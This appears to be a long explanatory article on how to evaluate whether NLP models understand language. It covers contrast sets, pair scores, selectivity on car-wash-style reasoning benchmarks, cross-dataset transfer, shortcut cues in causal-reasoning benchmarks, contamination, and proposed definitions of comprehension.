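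One task is to work out the order of events. In "Colonel Collins followed a normal progression once she was picked as a NASA astronaut", her selection came first. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order. The two sentences share the name, the topic and nearly all the other words, so a model that relies only on these can't get both right.

Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and most edits took between one and three minutes. They avoided looking at a model's answers while editing so that the test would not be tailored to that model's weaknesses. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original test to 84.2% on the edited reviews, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of cases. Researchers who had not written the edits scored about 94% on both sets, so the edits had not made the reviews harder for people. On one reading task, however, the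 researchers' score fell from 95.2% to 88.4%.

### What a low pair score means

Elangovan and colleagues illustrate pair scoring with three pairs of sentences and a model that makes two mistakes.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Pair |
|---|---|---|
| The movie is good. (wrong) | The movie is bad. (right) | wrong |
| The flower is pretty. (right) | The flowers are pretty. (wrong) | wrong |
| Tom did a great job. (right) | Jack did a great job. (right) | right |

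The model gets four of the six sentences right (66.7%), but only one of the three pairs (33.3%). The paper presents the lower figure as the score of a model that relies on spurious factors.

Pair scores are lower than ordinary accuracy for almost any imperfect model. If a model is right on two thirds of the sentences and its errors are independent, it gets both sentences right in $\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{2}{3}$, or about 44%, of the pairs. A model that guesses at random between two labels gets 50% of the sentences and 25% of the pairs right.

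Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, give an exact formula. If a model gets $a$ answers right on $n$ pairs, and those answers fall at random, the probability that it gets exactly $c$ pairs right is

$$P(c)=\frac{\binom{n}{c}\binom{n-c}{a-2c}\,2^{\,a-2c}}{\binom{2n}{a}}.$$

The numerator counts the ways to choose $c$ fully correct pairs, then the pairs with one right answer, then which answer is right in each of those pairs. In the three-pair example, $n=3$ and $a=4$, so the probability of exactly one correct pair is $3\times1\times4/15=0.8$. In the other 20% of cases, both errors fall in the same pair and the model gets two pairs right. Random errors would therefore most likely produce a score of one pair out of three, so that score alone is not evidence of spurious factors.

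The example is also weak because the correct label changes only in the first pair. A program that always answers "positive" would get five of the six sentences and two of the three pairs right, beating the model on both measures. Pairs whose two sentences share a label test whether a model ignores an irrelevant change, such as a different name. A test also needs pairs in which the label changes, to catch a model that gives the same answer regardless of the text.

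Johnson and Marasović separate consistency from accuracy by calculating relative consistency, the probability that a model with the same number of right answers, placed at random, would get no more pairs right than the tested model did. They applied it to four of the contrast sets built by Gardner and colleagues. All figures in the table are percentages. The fifth column is the product of the two accuracies, which is the pair score to expect if errors on the two versions are independent.

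| Task | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, edited | Both right | Both right if independent | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 | 29.8 | about 0 |
| Applying a passage to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 | 15.5 | 97.8 |
| Judging how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 95.2 |
| Deciding whether a statement supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 | 77.4 | 97.6 |

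The models in the first two rows have almost the same pair score, but for different reasons. The first is a parser, a program that works out grammatical structure. As in the spaghetti sentences, it has to decide whether a phrase such as "with forks" belongs to the verb or the noun. Gardner and colleagues found that the parser almost never changed its choice when the phrase changed. A parser with a fixed preference gets one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so its pair score is lower than it would be if its errors were independent.

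A pair score higher than independent errors would produce is weaker evidence of understanding. If some passages are harder than others, a model will tend to get both versions of the hard ones wrong and both versions of the easy ones right, however it works. Johnson and Marasović acknowledge that their formula assumes all items are equally difficult.

The same arithmetic applies to larger groups. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on simple questions arranged in families of four. The top five got 96–98% of single tries right, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Even if a family required only four right answers, independent errors at 97% accuracy would give $0.97^4$, or 88.5%. Most of the drop could therefore occur without a shortcut, though the lower figure still matters to a user who needs every answer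 to be right.

### The car-wash question

In February 2026, a question spread on social media: should someone who wants to wash their car walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away? The car has to be at the car wash, so the answer is "drive". Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 of the 53 models answered "walk" when asked once, usually because the distance was short. When the models were asked ten times, only five answered "drive" every time.

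A model can also answer "drive" without considering where the car needs to be. Perplexity's Sonar model answered "drive" on its first try, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It gave the same argument in all ten further tries, but concluded that the user should walk.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, argue that a model that always answers "drive" may not have considered the unstated requirement, and may instead treat driving as the safe answer to any question about walking or driving. To tell the difference, they write two versions of each scenario. In the Active version, the requirement applies, as when someone wants to wash a car. In the Removed version it doesn't, as when someone goes to the car wash to buy a gift card, so the right answer is "walk".

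Let $p_A$ be the probability that the model chooses the action the requirement calls for (here, driving) in the Active version, and $p_R$ the probability that it chooses the same action in the Removed version. Selectivity is the difference:

$$S=p_A-p_R.$$

A model that always answers "drive" has $p_A=p_R=1$, so $S=0$. A model that always answers "walk", or answers at random, also has $S=0$. Only a model that always answers "drive" for washing the car and "walk" for buying the gift card has $S=1$. Because $S$ compares two averages instead of requiring both answers in a pair to be right, it doesn't penalise random errors twice.

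Li and colleagues also average the accuracy on the two versions, which they call selective balanced accuracy (SBA):

$$\text{SBA}=\tfrac12\big(p_A+(1-p_R)\big)=\frac{1+S}{2}.$$

If we subtract this from the accuracy on Active questions alone, we get

$$p_A-\text{SBA}=\tfrac12\big(p_R-(1-p_A)\big).$$

Here $p_R$ is how often the model applies a requirement that isn't there, and $1-p_A$ is how often it misses one that is there. A test with only Active questions therefore gives a model a score above its balanced accuracy whenever the first error is more frequent than the second. The always-drive policy scores 100% on such a test, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

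GPT-5.4 had $p_A=0.92$ and $p_R=0.31$ on the main benchmark. Its selectivity is therefore $0.92-0.31=0.61$, and its balanced accuracy is about 0.81. The model missed the requirement in 8% of Active answers, but applied it in 31% of the answers where the requirement no longer held.

### CORE-100

Li and colleagues first built the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 prompts about everyday decisions, and tested 14 models on it. When an unstated requirement applied, the models chose correctly 84.2% of the time on average. Their average was lowest, at 61.5%, when the requirement was that an object be present, like the car at the car wash. HOB also contains versions of the prompts rewritten to remove the requirement, but these differ from the originals by ten words in length on average. Only 4 of 100 audited pairs met the researchers' standard for a minimal edit.

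They therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios with more closely matched versions. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" makes the object light enough for one person to carry. Five raters judged each version of 141 candidate scenarios. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four raters agreed on the better action and two other people confirmed that only the intended fact had changed. They fixed each batch before showing it to any model, then asked ten models each question seven times, with two actions to choose from.

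| Model | $p_A$ (requirement applies) | $p_R$ (requirement removed) | Selectivity $S$ | 95% interval for $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 | 0.82–0.92 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 | 0.78–0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 | 0.75–0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 | 0.74–0.89 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.795 | 0.72–0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 | 0.62–0.80 |
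| Qwen3-32B | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.653 | 0.58–0.72 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.24 | 0.637 | 0.56–0.71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 | 0.52–0.70 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 | 0.31–0.51 |
| *Human raters* | *0.96* | *0.10* | *0.867* | |

All ten models over-applied requirements more often than they missed them, so accuracy on the Active questions overstates how well each did. Selectivity also ranks the models differently, placing Claude Opus 4.6 fourth even though it got every Active question right.

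Only DeepSeek V4 Pro scored above the human reference of 0.867, though the intervals for the top four models all include that figure. The reference is somewhat too high because the researchers used the same ratings to choose the scenarios and to calculate the reference.

When a model fails, it almost always chooses the same action in both versions of a scenario. If we take each model's most common answer to each question, GPT-5.4 chose correctly in both versions of 63 scenarios. In 29, both of its answers were the action the requirement calls for, and in 8, both were the other action. It never got both versions wrong. Across the ten models, there was only one pair with both versions wrong, but we would expect about 18 if errors on the two versions were independent.

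Scenarios in which an object has to be present were again the hardest. On the Active versions, 73% of the models' answers were correct, compared with 92–100% for other kinds of requirement. GPT-5.4 got 47% right. On average, the models answered "drive" 46% of the time when asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car.

Li and colleagues collected these answers in July 2026. They didn't test GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, or the newer ChatGPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 covered in Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-6 vs Claude Opus 5.5 with 5 everyday prompts*.

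### Testing a remedy on one side only

A prompt that makes a model more cautious on every question will look like an improvement if the test contains only questions that call for caution. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six conditions. With no special instructions, it never answered correctly. Telling it to set out the situation, task, action and result raised its score to 85%, and adding details about the user and a role description raised it to 100%. The instructions changed the answer to this question, but with them the model might also have told the user to drive to buy a gift card, which doesn't require bringing the car.

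Li and colleagues tested three similar instructions on both versions of the CORE-100 scenarios, using four models. Only one of the twelve combinations of instruction and model produced a statistically reliable gain in selectivity, of 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the conditions for reaching the goal left its Active accuracy almost unchanged but made it over-apply requirements more often. When a fourth instruction told models to imagine that the most important object or place was missing, DeepSeek R1's selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53, although its Active accuracy hardly changed.

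Grading can also go wrong in this way. When GPT-5.4 was given a description of the original requirement while grading answers to the Removed questions, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. It made no such errors when given only the question, the correct answer and the response.

Another benchmark, SaliTrap, contains only traps. Wu, Xue and colleagues wrote its 1,145 requests for *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026). The requests are impossible to carry out, such as lighting a lighter 50 metres under water, and include numbers that could prompt a model to calculate. The correct response is to point out the problem and decline. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 54.8% of the time, while DeepSeek V4 Pro, which leads on CORE-100, did so only 14.4% of the time.

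These percentages are low partly because Wu and colleagues kept requests that had already misled a strong model. The task also differs from that in CORE-100, which always offers a workable action. Wu and colleagues found that models avoided many more traps when instructed to check whether a request was feasible. But a model that objected to every request would score 100%, so the benchmark can't show whether those instructions improved the models' judgement or just made them object more.

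### How distance and the errand combine

The pairs show whether an answer changes when the requirement goes away. To see how models weigh the requirement against the distance, Li and colleagues varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They asked seven models with publicly available weights about going to a car wash and about going to a coffee shop, where no car is needed. At each distance $d$ they measured

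$$s(d)=\log p(\text{walk})-\log p(\text{drive}),$$

which is positive when the model prefers walking. If a model recognised that the car has to be there and let this settle the matter, $s$ should stay below zero for the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues expected such a model's curve to be flat.

Every model's car-wash curve fell with distance much as its coffee-shop curve did, but was lower (the correlations ranged from 0.80 to 0.97). The table gives three examples.

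| Model | $s$ at 10 m, coffee shop | $s$ at 10 m, car wash | Shortest tested distance at which it prefers driving: coffee shop | Same: car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

For Qwen3-32B, the odds in favour of walking 10 metres are about 4,400 to 1 for coffee ($e^{8.4}$) and 130 to 1 for the car wash ($e^{4.9}$). Changing the errand from coffee to the car wash reduces the odds by a factor of about 33, but walking is still by far the more likely answer.

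GPT-OSS-120B prefers driving to the car wash at every distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to its weak preference for walking in general, since its car-wash curve slopes like the others. But at distances up to 200 metres, it prefers walking to the coffee shop and driving to the car wash, so it is selective in this scenario by their definition.

The same model did less well on other tests. On CORE-100, it chose correctly in only 48% of its answers when an object had to be present. In Wunderlich's test, where models also had to give a reason, it answered the car-wash question correctly once in ten tries. Li and colleagues had measured the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" directly, without letting the model write anything first. How researchers obtain an answer can therefore affect whether a model seems to consider the requirement.

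A flat curve is also a stricter standard than the question requires. If the car wash is 50 kilometres away, the distance and the need for the car are both good reasons to drive, so even a model that reasons well might become more confident as the distance grows. The slope shows that the model takes distance into account, which is a mistake only when distance outweighs the need for the car.

The correlations also don't show that the errand lowers the curve by the same amount at every distance. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the two curves is 8.8 at 10 metres but averages 4.9 over all distances.

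These results are hard to fit into the three categories. A model that only followed the heuristic "if it's near, walk" would have the same curve for both errands. These models respond to the relevant fact, the errand, but only as one consideration among others. Understanding, in Elangovan and colleagues' sense, would also require the right interplay between the words, so that "wash" stops a short distance from counting as a reason to walk. A model that roughly adds the two considerations together uses both facts but doesn't fully capture how one affects the other, so its behaviour falls between a heuristic and understanding.

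The same kind of weighing can produce correct choices. In another experiment, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper shop that didn't offer the service the customer needed. Five of six models made the right choice at every price, though their curves also resembled those for a shop that did offer the service. A model can therefore seem to understand one scenario and to follow a heuristic in another, depending on how much weight it gives each consideration.

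### Cues in the edit, and disagreement about the answer

Li and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour. They use "right for the wrong reason" to mean that a model answers the Active version correctly but fails to reverse its answer in the Removed version. Finding out how a model arrives at its choice requires evidence from inside the model. Gardner and colleagues similarly note that contrast sets can show that a model gets a distinction wrong but can't confirm that it has mastered it, because nobody can write every possible variation.

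A matched pair controls for the cues that both versions share, but the edit can introduce new ones. In the furniture scenario, a model might have learned to associate "couch" with vehicles and "lamp" with carrying by hand. It would then choose correctly in both versions without working out whether a person could lift the object. Testing several edits to the same scenario, such as describing an unusually light couch, would make this explanation easier to rule out. The raters also found the Removed versions somewhat less natural than the Active ones, which could affect the models' answers.

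Scoring pairs also requires people to agree on the right answer to both versions. Wunderlich reports that only 71.5% of 10,000 people answered "drive" to the original car-wash question. Some may have answered carelessly, but others may have pictured a different situation. Li and colleagues excluded disputed scenarios, including one that assumed a jewellery shop wouldn't replace watch batteries, when many do. This makes the answers in CORE-100 more reliable, but it leaves out the uncertainty people often face when they ask for advice.

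Selectivity weights both kinds of error equally, which is sensible for testing whether a model responds to the requirement. But the errors can have different consequences for someone who follows the advice. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the errand done, while walking to the car wash leaves the car dirty.

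## Checking whether the result carries over to other texts

Matched pairs show how a model responds to small changes in existing test items, but not how well it will do on texts from a different source (external validity). A developer can check external validity in four steps.

1. Define the population, including the language, the subject, whether the texts are written or spoken, and the accuracy the model has to reach. Elangovan and colleagues give the example of a model that has to be at least 70% accurate once it is in use.
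2. Draw a random sample of texts from that population and label it.
3. Test the model, without further training, on data that other people collected from other sources.
4. Change wording that should not affect the answer, and see whether the answer stays the same.

The kettle firm can test the model on a random sample of its own incoming messages to learn what accuracy to expect on them. It can also test the model on independent data, such as another firm's messages, to learn whether the model depends on something peculiar to its own, such as the Northgate line. Elangovan and colleagues compare this to replication in psychology. A model that does well on only one test set probably has a problem with internal validity, external validity or both.

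### Fake news and sarcasm

In *When Benchmarks Mislead*, Haroon (2026) took two datasets from different sources for each of three tasks: detecting fake news in Urdu, detecting fake news in English, and detecting sarcasm. For each task, Haroon fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa that covers 100 languages, on one dataset and tested it on the other. The datasets are roughly balanced, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

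| Task | Trained on | Accuracy on held-out texts from the same dataset | Tested on | Accuracy there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu fake news | Ax-to-Grind | 92.9% | Notri-Fact | 50.1% |
| Urdu fake news | Notri-Fact | 95.3% | Ax-to-Grind | 77.3% |
| English fake news | WELFake | 98.8% | ISOT | 50.0% |
| English fake news | ISOT | 100.0% | WELFake | 50.1% |
| Sarcasm | Sarcasm Corpus V2 (debate posts) | 78.7% | TweetEval Irony (tweets) | 64.0% |

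The table omits the transfer from tweets to debate posts. Haroon describes that result as a collapse in one place, but says elsewhere that a technical error prevented the run. The table also uses accuracy instead of the paper's main measure, macro F1, which averages a score for each class. The paper reports an F1 of 0.005 for the first row, but a model that called every article fake would get about 0.33.

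The model in the first row labelled 13,350 of the 13,388 Notri-Fact articles as fake, although only half of them are. Haroon attributes this to article length. In Ax-to-Grind, fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35, because the real ones tend to be short news dispatches. In Notri-Fact, both kinds average 160 to 170 words, so a model that had learned "long means fake" would call nearly all of them fake. A model trained on Notri-Fact can't learn this rule, which would explain why transfer in the other direction works better.

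The explanation is plausible, but the experiment meant to check it is inconclusive. Haroon cut all Ax-to-Grind articles to 50 words, retrained the model and got 92.2% on held-out articles, almost the same as before. So the first 50 words contain enough information besides length to classify most articles, but a model trained on the full articles could still have used length, content or both. A more direct test would be to shorten the Notri-Fact articles to about 35 words and see whether the original model then labels them real. The two datasets also differ in subject (Ax-to-Grind is mostly politics, while Notri-Fact has a lot of cricket and film), and the difference in either length or subject could bias a model towards one label.

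The English results are harder to explain. Haroon suggests that models trained on ISOT learn to recognise a publisher, because all of ISOT's real articles come from Reuters. But WELFake also includes Reuters articles, so this cue should have helped somewhat in both directions. Length is also an unlikely cause. WELFake's fake articles are longer on average (893 words against 679), but the model reads only the first 256 tokens, and the average WELFake article has 1,127 tokens. I don't think the study establishes why these two transfers failed.

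The sarcasm model carries over to tweets better than its drop of almost 15 points in accuracy might suggest. Even a model trained on the tweets gets only 68.5% on held-out tweets, so most of the drop seems to come from how hard the tweets are to classify, and only four or five points from the change of dataset.

Haroon proposes that researchers report three results for any text classifier: accuracy on held-out texts, accuracy on at least one other dataset without retraining, and accuracy with length controlled. Haroon also recommends comparing text lengths between the classes, testing transfer in both directions and counting how often the model predicts each label. These checks are easy to run, and the label counts reveal a failure that can't be seen from an accuracy of 50% alone. The sarcasm example suggests also reporting the accuracy of a model trained on the second dataset.

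### Changing words but keeping the reasoning

Changing a few words in the old items gives a narrower test than a new dataset, which differs from the old one in many ways, so the result is easier to interpret. Zgreabăn, Deoskar and Abzianidze (2025) did this for NLI in *MERGE* by replacing a word that the premise and the hypothesis share. For example, one could replace "children" with "students" in both "The children are playing football in the park" and "The children are outdoors". The second sentence would still follow from the first for the same reason.

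BERT-type language models generated the replacements. A program kept a replacement only if it belonged to the same word class as the original, was at least as probable as the original in that position, did not already occur in the sentence, and suited both the premise and the hypothesis. The researchers used only original items, called seeds, that had at least 20 acceptable variants, which left 2,222 seeds from SNLI and 7,679 from the two parts of MNLI. In a final check of 100 variants from each of the three sets, between 91 and 100 per set were fluent and kept the original reasoning.

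The variants are designed to keep the grammar, sentence length and word overlap of the seeds, so a model can still use most of its usual shortcuts. Hypothesis-only classifiers still got 57% of the SNLI variants and 51% of the MNLI variants right, compared with 33% for guessing. Because these cues remain, their absence can't explain a poor result, and a model that does well may still be relying on them.

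Models did about as well on single variants as on the seeds. Zgreabăn and colleagues then used a stricter score, which counts a seed as correct only if the model gets at least a certain share of its variants right. They raised this share until the score fell to the model's ordinary accuracy on the seeds. For most models, the share was then about 50%, from which the researchers conclude that the models generalise poorly.

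The 50% figure is less damning than it sounds. Let $a_i$ be the share of seed $i$'s variants that a model gets right, and $A(t)$ the share of seeds for which $a_i$ is at least $t$. Then

$$\int_0^1 A(t)\,dt=\text{the average of the } a_i .$$

So if a model is as accurate on the variants as on the seeds, its stricter score, averaged over all thresholds, equals its seed accuracy. The score starts above that level and ends below it, unless the model gets all or none of each seed's variants right. We would therefore expect a crossing near the middle from almost any imperfect model.

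Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 seeds right. It also gets every variant right for 85 seeds, half the variants right for 10, and none right for 5, which is again 90% overall. With a threshold of up to 50%, 95 seeds count as correct, and above 50% only 85 do. The score therefore crosses 90% at a threshold of 50%, even though the model gets either all or none of the variants right for 90 of the 100 seeds. The size of the drop at high thresholds is more informative than the crossing point. Zgreabăn and colleagues found significant drops at thresholds of 60% and above, which were particularly steep for the two large language models they tested, Gemma-2-9b and Llama-3.1-8B. But they also report that when models got the seed right, they got 97% of its variants right, which is a good result.

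Some of the remaining errors may come from the replacement words being rarer. They were probable in context but, on average, only about a third as common in general text as the words they replaced.

Rewording a question can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports results for 21 models on several rewordings of benchmark questions. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, the median model got 93.8% right in the original wording. For 18% of the questions it got right, it failed on at least one rewording, but for 64% of those it got wrong, it succeeded on at least one. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the median model had an ordinary score of 70.6%, but it got 46.1% of questions right under every wording and 87.2% right under at least one. The original wording is thus one sample from many possible wordings, and it doesn't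 systematically favour or disadvantage the models.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Humanity's First Exam tests the strongest current models with both repetition and variation. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models scored 96–98% on single tries but 85.8% when they had to be consistent. Each of the five could still solve every family of four related questions if allowed four tries and credited with any success, so the drop doesn't mean that some questions were beyond them. Across all 18 models, the gap between this lenient score and the consistent one ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

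Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of wrong answers involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image and 23% involved miscounting objects. Only 316 of the 544 questions contain images, so image questions produced about twice as many errors per question as text-only ones. Letting the models reason for longer helped far less with images than with text. These errors fall outside the three-way distinction, since a model can understand the question "How many mugs have no steam?" and still miscount the mugs.

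Kelly and colleagues also kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and only if reviewers agreed that a failure would look absurd, so the exam isn't a random sample of easy questions. The 85.8% can fairly be used to compare how consistent models are, but it doesn't estimate how often they fail on the easy questions that people ordinarily ask.

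### How to read a drop

A model's score can drop on new texts for reasons unrelated to how the model works. The texts may be harder, as the tweets were. The people who labelled them may have used a different definition, for instance of irony instead of sarcasm. A change in how common each label is can also lower some measures, and may have contributed to the protein model's fall in precision from 62.5% to 20%. Even after ruling out these causes, researchers can infer little about the reason for a drop from its size.

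Consider three invented models that each score 85% on a shop's reviews and 71% on posts from a forum.

- One relies on a signature that matches the writer's opinion in 85% of the reviews but only 71% of the posts.
- One is the word list from the earlier shop example, which gets 92% of ordinary texts right and 20% of negated or sarcastic ones. Such texts make up 10% of the reviews but 29% of the posts, so it gets $0.71\times0.92+0.29\times0.2\approx0.71$.
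- One combines word meanings correctly in most cases and gets 85% right when it knows the important words. In 40% of the posts the opinion depends on slang it has never seen, and there it guesses, so it gets $0.6\times0.85+0.4\times0.5=0.71$.

To tell them apart, a tester has to look at which posts each model gets wrong and what happens when somebody edits them.

| What to check | Spurious cue | Heuristic meeting rarer cases | Sound method meeting unfamiliar words |
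|---|---|---|---|
| Where the errors are | Where the cue is missing or goes with the other label | Where the context overrides the rule, as in negation and sarcasm | Where the meaning depends on words rare in the training data |
| Predicted labels | Often nearly all the same, if every new text has the cue or none does | Shifted in the direction of the rule | No consistent shift, unless the model has a default for unknown words |
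| An edit that should repair the answer | Adding or removing the cue, with the meaning unchanged | Rewriting the exception in plain words ("not good" as "bad") | Replacing the unknown word with a familiar synonym |
| Training data that should help | Texts from sources without the cue | More examples of the exceptions | A few examples of the new words |

Elangovan and colleagues cite earlier work in which models tended to be less confident on unfamiliar data. They had sampled the protein model's most confident predictions, so unfamiliar text is a less convincing explanation for its errors. But a model can still be confident when it misinterprets a word.

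The columns can also overlap, as they do for the unfamiliar word "heartwarming". A word list and a model that composes meanings both get "a heartwarming film" wrong in the same way, the first because the word isn't on the list and the second because it hasn't learned what the word means. Replacing the word with "good" corrects both. The difference shows only after developers have taught both models the word. Only the word list will then classify "hardly heartwarming" as favourable.

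It can be just as hard to tell whether a model fails because it relies on a spurious cue or because the text is unfamiliar. We would expect a model that uses a length rule to label nearly everything fake, and Haroon argues that only a single rule unrelated to meaning could produce this result. But a model that has seen real news only as short political dispatches might also label cricket reports fake because they don't resemble the real news it has seen. Slang and sarcasm may likewise appear in the same forum posts, so even breaking down the results by type of post leaves both as possible explanations.

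### When success carries over too easily

Good results on a second dataset are also ambiguous, because the two datasets may share a cue. If a rival kettle firm also sells through Northgate, the signature reader will pass the test on the rival's messages. Proebsting and Poliak found that an NLI classifier that had learned its cues from human-written hypotheses could use them on hypotheses written by GPT-4.

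*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where the second dataset is new but not independent of the first. CLADDER is a program that uses templates to generate yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, along with the correct answers. Researchers can generate new questions at any time, which seems to prevent models from having memorised them. But because the questions follow templates, many of those about the effect of a treatment can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities given and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease.

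Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, on surface features of the questions in CLADDER. It answered 87% of unseen questions correctly, about as many as current language models. They also fine-tuned four language models that had probably not been trained on CLADDER before. The models' scores rose from between 52% and 64% to above 80% after 2,000 examples, and above 94% after 16,000. Pacchiardi and colleagues had earlier rated CLADDER among the benchmarks least open to such shortcuts, so a search that finds few cues is weak evidence that a benchmark is free of them.

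The strongest language models may have learned the same patterns, because copies of CLADDER's data have circulated publicly since 2023. When Clarke and colleagues removed the background facts and the description of what causes what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. Without any of the probabilities, the answer can't be calculated, yet the models still scored well above the 50% expected from guessing. Some of this success might come from common sense about the situations described, but it does not come from the formal reasoning that CLADDER is supposed to test.

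On CounterBench, an independent benchmark with similar questions, leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%. Clarke and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' success was specific to CLADDER. But the random forest, trained only on CLADDER, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. The two benchmarks evidently share surface cues that let a program that can't reason about causes succeed on both. The language models' drop in accuracy is harder to explain. They may have learned patterns that only CLADDER contains, or something about CounterBench's questions may have misled them. Counting how often they answered "yes", as Haroon counted "fake" answers, would be a useful start.

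Training data that contains the test questions, known as contamination, can make a score look better than it is and then produce a misleading drop. Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the test and gets a share $a$ of unfamiliar questions right. Its score is

$$c+(1-c)\,a .$$

If a model has memorised the answers to a share $c=0.3$ of the test questions and answers the rest with accuracy $a=0.7$, it scores 79%. On new questions of the same difficulty it scores 70%, and the nine-point drop comes only from losing the memorised answers. If the second test has leaked to the same extent, the model scores 79% on both, and its ability seems to carry over perfectly.

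Keeping questions private protects against memorised answers, and according to Rojas, 432 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam are private. But a language model can still exploit cues that the private questions share with public ones. Clarke and colleagues therefore suggest withholding the generator as well as its questions or, failing that, always comparing language models with a simple model trained on the public data. On CounterBench, for example, a language model that scored 75% would be far above chance but still below a classifier that uses only surface features.

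## What would count as evidence of understanding

Elangovan and colleagues define true language understanding in terms of an ideal, so anyone testing for it first has to decide what the task requires. Some researchers list what a reader should know after reading a text, while others specify how the reader should arrive at an answer.

### What a reader should know, and how

Dunietz, Burnham and colleagues (2020) argue in *To Test Machine Comprehension, Start by Defining Comprehension* that a reading test should start from the content of a text. They object that test builders mostly look for questions that seem hard, which is like training as a sprinter by copying whatever exercises look difficult in the gym. Test builders also rarely ask about things that people find obvious but a program may well miss.

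For stories, they propose a "template of understanding", which consists of four groups of questions:

- spatial: where are the people and things in the story at each point?
- temporal: what happens, in what order, and how long does each state last?
- causal: how do events and states bring about other events and states?
- motivational: how do beliefs, desires and emotions lead to actions?

In their example, a dog called Rover runs out of the door into the rain, barks when he feels it and runs back inside. To fill in the template, a reader has to explain why Rover ran inside instead of staying where he was. A full answer includes the facts that it was raining, that things outside get wet in the rain and things inside don't, that running to a place results in being there, and that most dogs prefer to stay dry. People would rarely state most of this. Dunietz and colleagues regard the template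 as a minimum because it leaves out, for instance, the story's message.

Ray Choudhury, Rogers and Augenstein (2022), in *Machine Reading, Fast and Slow*, reply that a model can extract the right information by the wrong process. It might say that Rover wanted to get out of the rain only because characters in stories usually go indoors for that reason. They therefore set three conditions for human-level competence at a task:

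1. The model performs the task correctly.
2. It relies mainly on information that a competent speaker would also find relevant.
3. It does so consistently, even when the texts change in ways that don't trouble competent speakers.

The relevance condition allows patterns that people haven't noticed, provided they would accept them once they learned of them. A model that predicted patients' health from unknown drug interactions would qualify, but one that used the release dates of Marvel films would not. The consistency condition uses people as the standard, so it doesn't need a formal definition of out-of-distribution text, which nobody has.

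The two proposals complement each other, because a list of content doesn't rule out shortcuts and the three conditions don't specify which questions to ask. A model could meet all three conditions on questions about dates, and we still wouldn't know whether it knows why Rover ran inside.

### Comparing dates and resolving pronouns

Ray Choudhury and colleagues applied their conditions to two skills, comparison and coreference resolution. In the comparison example, a passage dates the film *Blind Shaft* to 2003 and *The Mask of Fu Manchu* to 1932, and the question is which came out earlier. The reader should recognise that the question asks for the smaller of two dates, find both dates in the passage and compare them. Coreference resolution means recognising that different expressions refer to the same thing. To answer "Who was born in Hawaii?" from "Barack Obama was the 44th president of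 the US. He was born in Hawaii", the reader has to connect "He" with Obama.

They trained five models, RoBERTa-large and four sizes of BERT, on about 20,000 questions for each skill, and then changed the test questions so that the right answer changed too. To test comparison, they replaced the comparing word with its opposite, such as "earlier" with "later", and included some opposites that did not occur in the training questions. To test coreference, they altered 100 passages by hand, adding a sentence that made somebody else the answer while leaving the original answer in the text.

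The table shows F1 scores, which measure how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer.

| Model | Comparison, original | Familiar opposite | Unfamiliar opposite | Coreference, original | Coreference, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 99.4 | 98.9 | 77.2 | 92.0 | 70.7 |
| BERT-large | 98.9 | 93.1 | 68.7 | 86.2 | 50.8 |
| BERT-base | 98.4 | 91.8 | 58.1 | 82.5 | 39.2 |
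| BERT-medium | 97.4 | 96.5 | 64.4 | 74.0 | 35.8 |
| BERT-small | 68.2 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 67.2 | 29.4 |

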